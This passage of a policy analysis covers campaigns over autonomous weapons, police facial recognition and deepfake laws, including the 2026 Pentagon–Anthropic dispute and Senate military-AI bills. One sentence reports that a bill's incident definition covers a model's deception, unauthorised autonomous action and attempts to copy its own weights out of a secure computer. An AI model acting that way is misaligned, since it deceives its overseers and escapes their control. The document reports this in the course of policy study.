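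Such a treaty would lack the main military powers. China, India and Russia took no part in the landmine negotiations. The United States attended, tried to weaken the text and never joined. Defenders of the landmine treaty reply that it almost ended the trade in mines and made even non-members reluctant to use them. That effect has limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

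Shaming governments would be a harder way to enforce a norm against autonomous weapons than one against landmines. A mine leaves a crater and an injured person, so outsiders can see who is breaking the norm. But a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one that a pilot guided by remote control, and without evidence of which it was, nobody can shame the government that launched it.

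Rosert and Sauer preferred to stay in the CCW and change how it makes decisions, since consensus is a tradition there that the convention does not strictly require. This change would remove the veto over starting negotiations, but it would not bring in the military powers, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. The choice is therefore between a strong treaty without the leading users of the technology and a weak, perhaps nonbinding, text that they might sign.

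### The Anthropic dispute reaches Congress

While diplomats prepared for Geneva, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought autonomous weapons before the US Congress. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon retaliated with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented against a prominent American technology company.

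Within about a week in early June, several Democratic senators introduced bills. The first was Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. Before the Pentagon deployed an autonomous weapon or another high-consequence AI system, an official at the level of under secretary or above would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review, and that trained operators could override it. Congress would get 15 days' notice before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards. The bill also shows that worries about alignment had reached military legislation. Its definition of an incident includes deceptive behaviour by a model, unauthorised autonomous action, and a model's attempt to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) out of a secure computer.

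Mark Kelly followed on 4 June with the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff on 8 June with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Stand-alone bills like these rarely pass, so the senators aimed to get their proposals into the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence, introduced their own text on 8 June. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted most of that text, and large parts of Kelly's bill, into the draft authorisation bill that the committee finished on 10 June.

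The committee's text would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and would leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility" for it. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check performance against adversaries who adapt, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A central register would collect failures and near misses. The text would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand had also wanted to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the text would not do so.

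Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the draft's restrictions in its headline. The article describes a ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment and on using AI to track or profile people in the United States. A weapon that selects and attacks its own targets would remain legal if a person could supervise it and switch it off. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary promotes a new combatant command for them. Stop Killer Robots wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft does not include.

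The Senate bill was not yet law either, and the two chambers had not agreed on a final wording. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own policy, and leaves it more discretion. On 14 July a motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed because it got 50 votes to 46 and needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill that the House had passed with one that had only got through committee in the Senate. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published a week later, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to include limits.

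### How much did the campaign contribute?

The campaign had little to do with the timing of the bills. It had been asking governments for limits since 2013, and the burst of bills came three months after the Pentagon punished a company. Liang attributes the senators' interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. Congress had already taken a much smaller step, as the legal institute LawAI lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons in the previous year's defence act.

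The committee's wording seems to come mainly from the Pentagon. The committee chose the military's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", over the campaigners' "meaningful human control". The military's phrase comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive, written before the campaign launched and before Article 36 proposed the alternative. The standard definition of an autonomous weapon also started in American military policy, and the campaign adopted it later.

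"Ultimate human responsibility" is a better candidate for campaign influence. The phrase was Kelly's, and *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits him with adding the provision to the defence bill. It resembles the principle of human responsibility that the CCW's experts agreed in 2019, in talks that probably would not have existed without the campaign. The list of requirements, which covers supervision, information and the power to intervene, also looks like an attempt to define the control that campaigners had long demanded. But these resemblances are weak evidence, because Pentagon policy already described weapons that operators can supervise and stop, and a Senate drafter could have written the whole list without reading anything from the CCW talks.

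The campaign's most plausible contribution is indirect. By 2026 it had spent more than a decade making human control over weapons a familiar demand, so politicians and journalists already recognised the issue when Anthropic refused, and senators did not have to explain from scratch why a machine should not choose whom to kill. On 5 June, while the senators were drafting, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that contains the department's own phrase, which may now need to be written into statute to remain in force.

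## Facial recognition: from error tests to local bans and partial reversals, 2016–2026

The campaign against police use of facial recognition had evidence that campaigners against autonomous weapons lacked. Companies were already selling the software, so researchers could measure its mistakes, and some mistakes had harmed people because police were already using it. Campaigners also took the issue to city councils, which decide by majority vote. San Francisco passed a ban in May 2019, less than three years after the first major study of police use. Other cities and the state of Virginia followed, but in 2022 Virginia and New Orleans restored much of their police's power to use the software.

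Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and scores how similar they are to the numbers for other faces. Police mostly use it to identify an unknown person. They search a database of arrest photos or driving licences, and the software returns either every face above a chosen score, called the threshold, or the faces with the highest scores. An officer then decides whether any of them is the right person. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

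### Measuring the police and the software

In October 2016, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle of Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up*, based on a year of records requests to more than 100 police departments. The report found that police could search the faces of over 117 million American adults, about half the total. Most had never committed a crime. At least 26 states let police search driving-licence photos. Of the 52 agencies that used or had used facial recognition software, four had a public policy on it and nine checked their officers' searches for misuse. The researchers knew of no agency that required a warrant. The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, ran a system that handled 8,000 searches a month, and officers could use it without reasonable suspicion.

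Garvie and colleagues proposed moderate limits. They considered police use of facial recognition inevitable and didn't try to stop it. They wanted police to have reasonable suspicion before any search, to get a court order before searching driver's licence photos, and to use live scanning of street cameras only in life-threatening emergencies. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests the software, to check for racial bias. An appendix contained a model law that legislators could copy.

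The launch was well prepared. According to The Intercept (2016), civil rights groups received advance copies, and dozens of them signed a joint letter. Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016) lists Democratic Senator Al Franken and Republican Representative Jason Chaffetz among those calling for reform. Chaffetz chaired the House Oversight Committee, which held a hearing in March 2017 on the FBI's use of the technology.

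In a later account of its impact, Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* credits the study with driving that hearing. It also lists among the study's results a Maryland bill based on the model law, regular bias tests at NIST, and the end of face searches of licence photos in Vermont, where the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the research in its lobbying. The hearing may also have had other causes, because Congress's own auditors had criticised the FBI's system a few months before the study appeared.

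The next influential measurement came from *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial software products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The standard test sets were mostly light-skinned (80% in one, 86% in another), so a product could score well while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

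Overall, the products were right between 88% and 94% of the time. The error rates for the four groups were very different:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Photo quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent photos of people with a wide range of skin types. All three products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

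*Gender Shades* tested how accurately software guesses a person's sex, whereas police use facial recognition to identify people, a task the researchers left to future work. Campaigners nevertheless cited the study in letters about police use. The three companies whose software it tested responded faster than any legislature. Within about seven months, all three had released new versions that cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points, which made the study's most striking numbers out of date. Amazon's software, which the study had not covered, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women in August 2018.

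### Twenty-eight members of Congress

By then the ACLU had tested Amazon's product, Rekognition, on the task police use it for. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU of Northern California built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of the House and Senate. It left Rekognition on its default setting, which reported any match that scored at least 80%. The test, which cost $12.33, matched 28 members to photos of other people.

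That is a false-match rate of 5.2% across the 535 members. But the software compared each face with 25,000 others, or about 13.4 million comparisons in total, and produced only about two false matches per million. A very low error rate per comparison still produces many false matches when the database is large, and police databases are far larger than 25,000 photos.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with one in 25 other members. Only about eleven members of colour were falsely matched, so the test was too small to measure the gap precisely.

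Amazon objected to the test's 80% confidence threshold. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson compares that setting to one for recognising hot dogs and chairs, and says police should use 95% or more. Wood (2018), writing for Amazon, recommends at least 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Amazon also reran the test at 99% with a database about 30 times larger and got no false matches.

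The ACLU replied that 80% was Amazon's default, that the company did not ask customers how they planned to use the software, and that its website showed the same setting in an identity verification example. A sheriff's department in Oregon was already searching arrest photos with Rekognition. Snow also argued that a different threshold would not remove the danger, because police could still use the software to track protesters and immigrants.

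Amazon was right that careful users could avoid most of these errors, but as the ACLU pointed out, nothing obliged police to be careful. Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more genuine matches, so a detective without a lead has a reason to lower it. The test measured mistakes, so it could not support Snow's last point, which was about whether accurate tracking was acceptable.

The test drew attention because it misidentified the people the ACLU wanted to persuade. Members of Congress didn't have to understand thresholds to be annoyed that they were on the list. The 28 were Republicans and Democrats from across the country, and six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. The false matches led to no arrests, but they put the members in the position of someone the police might wrongly suspect. Buolamwini and Gebru had also used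 photos of legislators, but mainly because the portraits were public and free to use.

Five of the 28 members of Congress wrote to Amazon the same day. Lewis and Jimmy Gomez demanded a meeting, while Senator Ed Markey and two other representatives asked about sales to police. The letters showed attention but were not legislation, and the issue had already drawn some attention before the test. The Black Caucus had written to Amazon, and nearly 70 civil rights groups had asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to governments. Markey later sponsored a federal moratorium in 2020 and 2026, but he had worked on privacy for years and might have done so without the test.

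The ACLU repeated the test in August 2019 on California's 120 state legislators and got 26 false matches. One of the misidentified legislators was Phil Ting, who was already sponsoring a bill to keep facial recognition off police body cameras. The bill became law that October as a three-year moratorium.

### City councils act first

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to ban city departments from using facial recognition. The ban was one clause of a broader ordinance, under which departments would need the board's approval, a public policy on its use and a yearly audit for any other surveillance technology. The ban did not cover businesses, private citizens or federal agents.

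An older campaign contributed a good deal to the ordinance. The ACLU had been promoting local control of police surveillance since 2016, and in November 2018 voters approved a general "privacy first" policy, which the ordinance put into effect. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's rethinking to the false arrest of Denise Green, a driver whom police had held at gunpoint after a camera misread a licence plate, an incident that did not involve facial recognition. The ban changed little for the police, because they had stopped testing the software in 2017.

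*Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance & Facial Recognition Ban*, a fact sheet from the ordinance's sponsor, Peskin, cites both the risks of surveillance and the research on misidentification of women and people of colour. The coalition's statement after the vote, in ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, is almost entirely about surveillance.

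The surveillance argument suited this varied coalition because a libertarian who distrusts Washington and a campaigner against racist policing could support the same ban without agreeing on much else. The coalition included the racial justice group Color of Change, organisations for immigrants, homeless people and transgender people, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. It also included the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants states to resist federal power. When Virginia's legislature passed a ban in 2021, the center welcomed it partly as an obstacle to federal surveillance (Tenth Amendment Center, 2021).

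Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans in 2019. Boston, New Orleans and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Minneapolis in early 2021. Portland's law also covered businesses open to the public. Campaigners got binding laws, the fourth of the five outcomes, by starting in sympathetic cities while Congress was still at the first outcome.

### Congress holds hearings

Eight days after San Francisco's vote, the House Oversight Committee held the first of two hearings on facial recognition that spring. Buolamwini, Garvie and a lawyer from the ACLU testified, so the panel represented all three measurements. Elijah Cummings, the committee's Democratic chairman, and Jim Jordan, its senior Republican, wanted limits on the technology. Democrats focused on errors affecting Black people, and Republicans on the FBI's access to the driver's licence photos of people who had done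 nothing wrong. A third hearing followed in January 2020.

Congress took up the issue but passed no law. Cummings died in October 2019 and the pandemic soon took over the agenda, but the groups involved also disagreed about the remedy. Georgetown had proposed rules, the ACLU wanted a moratorium, and police and manufacturers wanted to keep the technology. Members who agreed there was a problem had no single proposal to vote for.

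### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, and it later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft then promised not to sell facial recognition software to American police until a federal law regulated it.

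George Floyd's murder was a focusing event for policing in general. Facial recognition played no part in it, but campaigners against the software benefited because they had spent four years building a case that connected the software with racism. The companies had been reluctant to engage with that case two years earlier, when Amazon was still disputing the ACLU's test. Their pauses in sales had a limited effect because most police departments bought their software from smaller specialised companies, which went on selling it.

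Robert Williams, a Black man, then came forward. Detroit police had arrested him at home in front of his family in January 2020, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image of a shoplifter, and had held him for about 30 hours. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) describes him as the first person known to have been jailed because of such an error.

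The story appeared on 24 June, after the companies had announced their pauses. Boston's council passed its ban the same day, and four members of Congress introduced a federal moratorium the next day, but both measures had evidently been in preparation. Williams's case therefore had little influence on the events of June 2020. Its effect came later, through a lawsuit that the ACLU helped to bring. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police must find other evidence against a person before putting them in a photo line-up, and may not tell the witness that the person was identified using facial recognition. They must also tell defendants when they have used facial recognition.

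### Inaccuracy or surveillance?

The two main ways of framing the harm lead to different remedies. Better software should remove the objection that facial recognition makes mistakes, especially about Black people, but it strengthens the objection that governments can use the technology to follow anyone anywhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made both arguments on the day of San Francisco's vote. It condemned the errors, but added that even without them the police could track people to worship, to protests or to a lover's home.

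Technical progress can undo the first frame, just as it can undo the objection that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. In NIST's tests, the best software failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches of a very large photo database in 2014, but only 0.2% in 2018. In December 2019, NIST tested 189 products on the simpler task of comparing two photos, and found that many gave between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The best products had much smaller gaps. Lewis (2021), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, cites a later NIST study that found a large gain in accuracy, with fewer errors linked to race or gender in the better systems.

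Virginia offers the clearest evidence that campaigning against facial recognition for its inaccuracy can backfire. The law that replaced the state's ban in 2022 allows police to use only products that score at least 98% in a NIST test (Plural Policy, *SB 741*, 2022). A draft in the Virginia General Assembly (2022) also required "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. The drafters had turned the campaigners' complaint into a purchasing standard, so police could use facial recognition again if they chose software that met it.

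The standard is weaker than it sounds. The 98% is the true positive rate, or how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Wrongful arrests come from false positives, when it picks out somebody else. NIST also runs many of its tests on clear photos such as mugshots, while detectives often have a dark, tilted frame from a shop camera. Police can also misuse a correct list of possible suspects by treating the first name as the answer.

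For these reasons the inaccuracy frame has held up better than the fall in error rates would lead one to expect. San Francisco passed its ban six months after NIST reported the twentyfold improvement. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida. Such cases are no longer strong evidence that the software cannot work, but they do support rules on what the police must do before acting on a match. Campaigners who want a complete ban need the surveillance frame, which doesn't depend on error rates but has fewer identifiable victims.

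### The reversals

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition software in December 2020, after the police department admitted it had hidden its use from the council for years. Homicides then rose, and Reuters (2022) reported that they were 67% higher over two years than over the previous two and that the police chief wanted every tool available. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police use the software again. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) sets out the conditions, which include a judge's approval and a list of 39 violent crimes. The ACLU of Louisiana objected that there was no evidence the software would reduce violence.

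Virginia's ban lasted even less time. It took effect in July 2021, and the legislature voted to replace it the following March. The law barred local police from buying or using the software without the legislature's express authorisation, so supporters of the police only had to pass one. *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), from the Security Industry Association, the manufacturers' trade group, reports that a majority of each party in both chambers supported the replacement. Every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus voted for it, so the argument about racial bias had not persuaded them to keep a complete ban.

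The ACLU of Virginia, defence lawyers and racial justice groups opposed the change. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity also raised concerns, according to the ACLU of Virginia. The left–right coalition therefore still existed, but it faced an opposing coalition. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) argues that targeted rules can address accuracy and privacy without the unintended effects of a ban. It cites Portland, where the mayor had to ask the public for help identifying suspects four months after the city's ban took effect.

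San Francisco voters weakened the city's rules in March 2024. Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E* records that 54% approved a measure from Mayor London Breed that lets police install cameras without further approval and try new surveillance technology unless the supervisors object. The 2019 ban remained law, but Mission Local (2024) reported that the City Attorney's Office warned the measure would open a loophole in it. Catherine Stefani, who had cast the only vote against the ban, was a prominent supporter of the measure.

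Rising accuracy probably mattered less to these reversals than rising crime. New Orleans passed its ban when crime was low, and the mayor argued for lifting it by citing murders rather than NIST tests, although improved software made the change easier to defend. When a campaign wins during a favourable public mood, its opponents are likely to try again once the mood changes, and the campaigners against facial recognition had few organised voters to defend the bans.

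### What lasted

Facial recognition remained more restricted than in 2016 despite the reversals. Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, counts 15 states that limited police use by the end of 2024, up from 12 two years earlier. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local governments a year later. The counts are not quite comparable, since Laperruque includes New Jersey, where the limit comes from a court ruling. California is an exception to the growth, because its moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023 and the legislature has not replaced it.

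Most of the surviving state laws resemble Georgetown's proposal rather than the cities' bans. Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first states to require a warrant for facial recognition searches. Six states limit searches to serious crimes, and five require the authorities to tell defendants about them. Georgetown's proposal may have been easier to accept because a detective with a picture of a robbery in progress can usually get a warrant, whereas a ban rules out the search in every case. The demand for bans still helped, because the threat of one gave manufacturers and police a reason to accept rules. By 2022, the industry association itself was calling for regulation.

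Seven states also prohibit arrests based solely on a match. Laperruque considers this protection weak because a match can influence the rest of the investigation. An officer may show a witness the suggested face, and the witness may then identify that person. Detroit's lawsuit settlement addresses this problem directly, giving the city a stricter rule than any of the seven states has.

Local restrictions are also difficult to enforce. New Orleans's 2022 ordinance allowed searches only for specific violent crimes. But Project NOLA, a private organisation run by a former police officer, equipped the city with more than 200 facial recognition cameras and sent officers live alerts about people on its lists.

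The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) calls the police's use of these alerts a clear violation of the ordinance. State laws can also fail against companies abroad. Michigan Public (2025) reports that five Illinois residents sued PimEyes, a website that finds people from a photo of their face. Their lawyers looked for the company in Georgia, Dubai and Belize, found no one to serve with the lawsuit, and dropped the case after nearly two years.

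### Europe bans live scanning, with exceptions

European campaigners focused mainly on mass surveillance. In late 2020 a coalition of civil liberties groups launched "Reclaim Your Face", which asked the European Union to ban biometric mass surveillance in public places. Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as their faces. The coalition started a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign it, but the petition fell far short of that number.

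The coalition did better in the European Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted their police to keep it, and the final AI Act of 2024 is a compromise. Since February 2025 it has forbidden police to scan faces live in public places, except in three situations:

- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
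- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority, and a national law that permits the scanning. In an emergency, they can start scanning before they have approval, but must apply for it within 24 hours. Searches of recorded footage remain legal under looser conditions, and the Act does not apply to national security.

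The dates of the drafts suggest that the campaign changed little in this clause. The Commission had considered a temporary ban in early 2020, before the coalition launched, and its April 2021 proposal already contained a ban with much the same three exceptions. Negotiators dropped Parliament's complete ban, but the final text included a ban, absent from the Commission's draft, on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

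### Immigration enforcement revives the issue

American city bans apply to city employees. Minneapolis barred its police from using facial recognition in 2021, but the ban did not bind the thousands of federal immigration agents who arrived in Minnesota in early 2026. The agents carried Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that the app was integral to the operation, in which agents made 4,000 arrests by the city's estimate.

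Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also planned to share an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face, potentially with more than a thousand agencies, Cox (2026) reported in June in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some local police already had it. This was close to what campaigners in San Francisco had warned of in 2019, when they said facial recognition would entangle people with ICE.

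Advocates could now point to identifiable victims, and legislators responded. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes how advocates in New York City cited the danger to immigrants to argue for limits on face and voice scans in businesses and homes. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would bar immigration officers from using or possessing biometric surveillance systems and require them to delete the data already collected, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement*.

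On 25 September Markey and four colleagues reintroduced the broader moratorium first proposed in 2020. Kimery (2026) explains in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that federal agencies could use biometric surveillance only with explicit authorisation from Congress. States would have to pass similar bans to receive certain federal grants, which would extend the policy to police forces not covered by city bans. All five sponsors are Democrats. Framing the issue around immigration has given campaigners victims to cite, which their argument against surveillance had lacked. But it has also tied the issue to one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, whereas the 2019 hearings drew much of their force from Republicans who distrusted the FBI.

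## Deepfakes: rules on elections and laws on sexual images, 2017–2026

Campaigners against facial recognition usually raised errors and surveillance together, but concern about deepfakes split into two campaigns. One warned that fabricated videos would deceive voters, and the other that people would use the same software to make sexual images of women and girls without their consent. Because the technology was the same, the campaigns allow an unusually direct comparison of two ways of framing a risk.

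By the end of 2025, 28 states had rules on election deepfakes, but a federal judge had struck down California's strictest ones, and Congress had passed none. Almost every state had made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. Congress had too, with only two House members voting against the bill.

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The early software trained a neural network on hundreds of photos of two people until it could redraw one face with the other's expressions. This took patience and a powerful computer, and celebrities were the easiest targets because so many pictures of them were online. Later image generators needed only one ordinary photo, and by 2023 a schoolboy could use a phone app to make a convincing nude picture of a classmate.

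### Fear of a stolen election

In May 2019 a video spread on social media in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seemed drunk. Somebody had slowed a genuine recording to about three-quarters of its normal speed, and Facebook refused to remove the clip. This required no AI, but the video showed how quickly a doctored clip of a politician could spread, and it became the focusing event for the campaign on deepfakes. Three weeks later the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes under its Democratic chairman, Adam Schiff, who was worried about the 2020 presidential election.

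Fortune (2019) reported that many experts shared Schiff's fear. Giorgio Patrini, whose company Deeptrace sold software for detecting deepfakes, wrote in *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019) that deepfakes were "already destabilizing political processes". He cited a case in Gabon connected with an attempted military coup and another in Malaysia that threatened a prominent politician with prison. No one proved that either video was a deepfake. The suspicion alone caused real harm, which a law against making deepfakes can do little to prevent.

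Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes in 2019, making it a crime to create and publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California followed in October with a law that covered the last 60 days of a campaign and let candidates sue. Most of the states that acted later required a label instead of banning the material. The great majority passed their laws after 2022, when image and voice generators became cheap and easy to use.

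In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law against artificial voices in automated calls also covered voices made with AI. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. The Commission could move this fast because it only had to interpret an old law, while Congress would have had to pass a new one. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had sponsored a bill to ban deceptive AI-made depictions of federal candidates, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley had cosponsored it. A committee approved the bill in May 2024 over objections about political speech, but the full Senate never voted on it.

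The predicted catastrophe did not happen in 2020 or 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 deepfakes from elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The early warnings may have helped by making voters and platforms more careful. But a campaign loses some credibility when it predicts a disaster by a certain date and the disaster doesn't happen.

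### California's laws in court

California tried again in 2024 with much stricter rules. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, Assembly Bill 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing election material with certain kinds of deceptive content. The ban covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. A companion bill, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election.

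Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 17 September 2024. That summer Christopher Kohls, a conservative who makes parody videos, had published a fake campaign advertisement in which a copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". The video did not cause AB 2839, which a legislator had introduced in February, before the video existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). But Newsom cited the video when signing the bill, which made it easy for critics to say that the law was aimed at satire.

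Kohls sued the same day. American courts give political speech more protection than almost any other kind, and the Supreme Court has held that a statement does not lose that protection merely because it is false. A law that restricts political speech because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny, meaning the state must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2839 because it did not use the least restrictive means (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). A politician targeted by a fake video can still deny it, publish the real recording, or sue for defamation.

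Newsom's office expected to win, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that satire remained "alive and well in California". In August 2025 Mendez, the trial judge, struck down AB 2655 and, later that month, AB 2839. The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that AB 2839 discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker". The newspaper reports that he struck down both laws on constitutional grounds. But according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers, he held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that overrides state law and protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

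California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides were still filing briefs in March 2026. The rulings do not bind judges in other states. Kohls and a Minnesota legislator also challenged Minnesota's law, but failed to get an early injunction. Laws that only require a label on paid advertisements have a better chance of surviving than AB 2839 did, because they leave the speaker free to publish. Still, the judgment is a warning to other legislatures that courts are less likely to uphold a law the more it does to stop deceptive political videos.

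Even the rules that no court has blocked cover little. Nearly half the states had none at the end of 2025. The others usually restrict only deceptive depictions of a candidate in the weeks before a vote, so a campaign can still use AI in place of stock footage. Texas has the oldest law, which covers only videos published in the 30 days before an election. An unlabelled AI-made advertisement in the 2026 midterms was therefore not necessarily illegal, so the amount of such advertising is a poor measure of whether the laws deter anyone.

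### What people used deepfakes for

Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. It classified 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent, the number that later campaigners quoted most. VICE reported that all of the pornographic videos targeted women. The report's foreword, however, focused on politics and crime, and warned that democracies needed "defensive countermeasures".

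Supporters of election laws could fairly reply that 96% of the videos need not mean 96% of the harm, since a single fake of a president on the eve of an election might do more damage than thousands of fakes of actresses. The count also relied on English-language sources and may have missed much of what circulated elsewhere. But it did show that sexual deepfakes were already causing harm at scale, while harm to elections was still mostly a forecast.

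The number did not prompt Congress to act. At the Intelligence Committee's hearing in 2019, law professor Danielle Citron had told members about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies circulated a fake sex video to silence her. Congress had therefore heard about a named victim from a credible witness early on, but almost six years passed before it acted.

The states were faster because they could amend their existing laws against sharing intimate images without consent to cover deepfakes. Citron was also a leader of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which grew out of a campaign that Holly Jacobs started in 2012 after intimate pictures of her appeared online without her consent. The group dislikes the journalists' term "revenge porn" because many offenders aren't seeking revenge and "porn" implies that the victim took part. One of its lawyers, Mary Anne Franks, wrote a model criminal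 statute. Only a few states had such laws when the campaign began, and nearly all did a decade later.

Defendants challenged state laws against sharing private sexual images without consent on free speech grounds, but the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota upheld them between 2018 and 2020. The judges accepted that protecting sexual privacy is a compelling interest and that a law this narrow could serve it without restricting much else. When deepfakes appeared in late 2017, campaigners already had a kind of statute that legislators knew. In 2019 Virginia added falsely created images to its existing offence. In the same month that California passed its first law on election deepfakes, it also gave victims of sexual deepfakes the right to sue.

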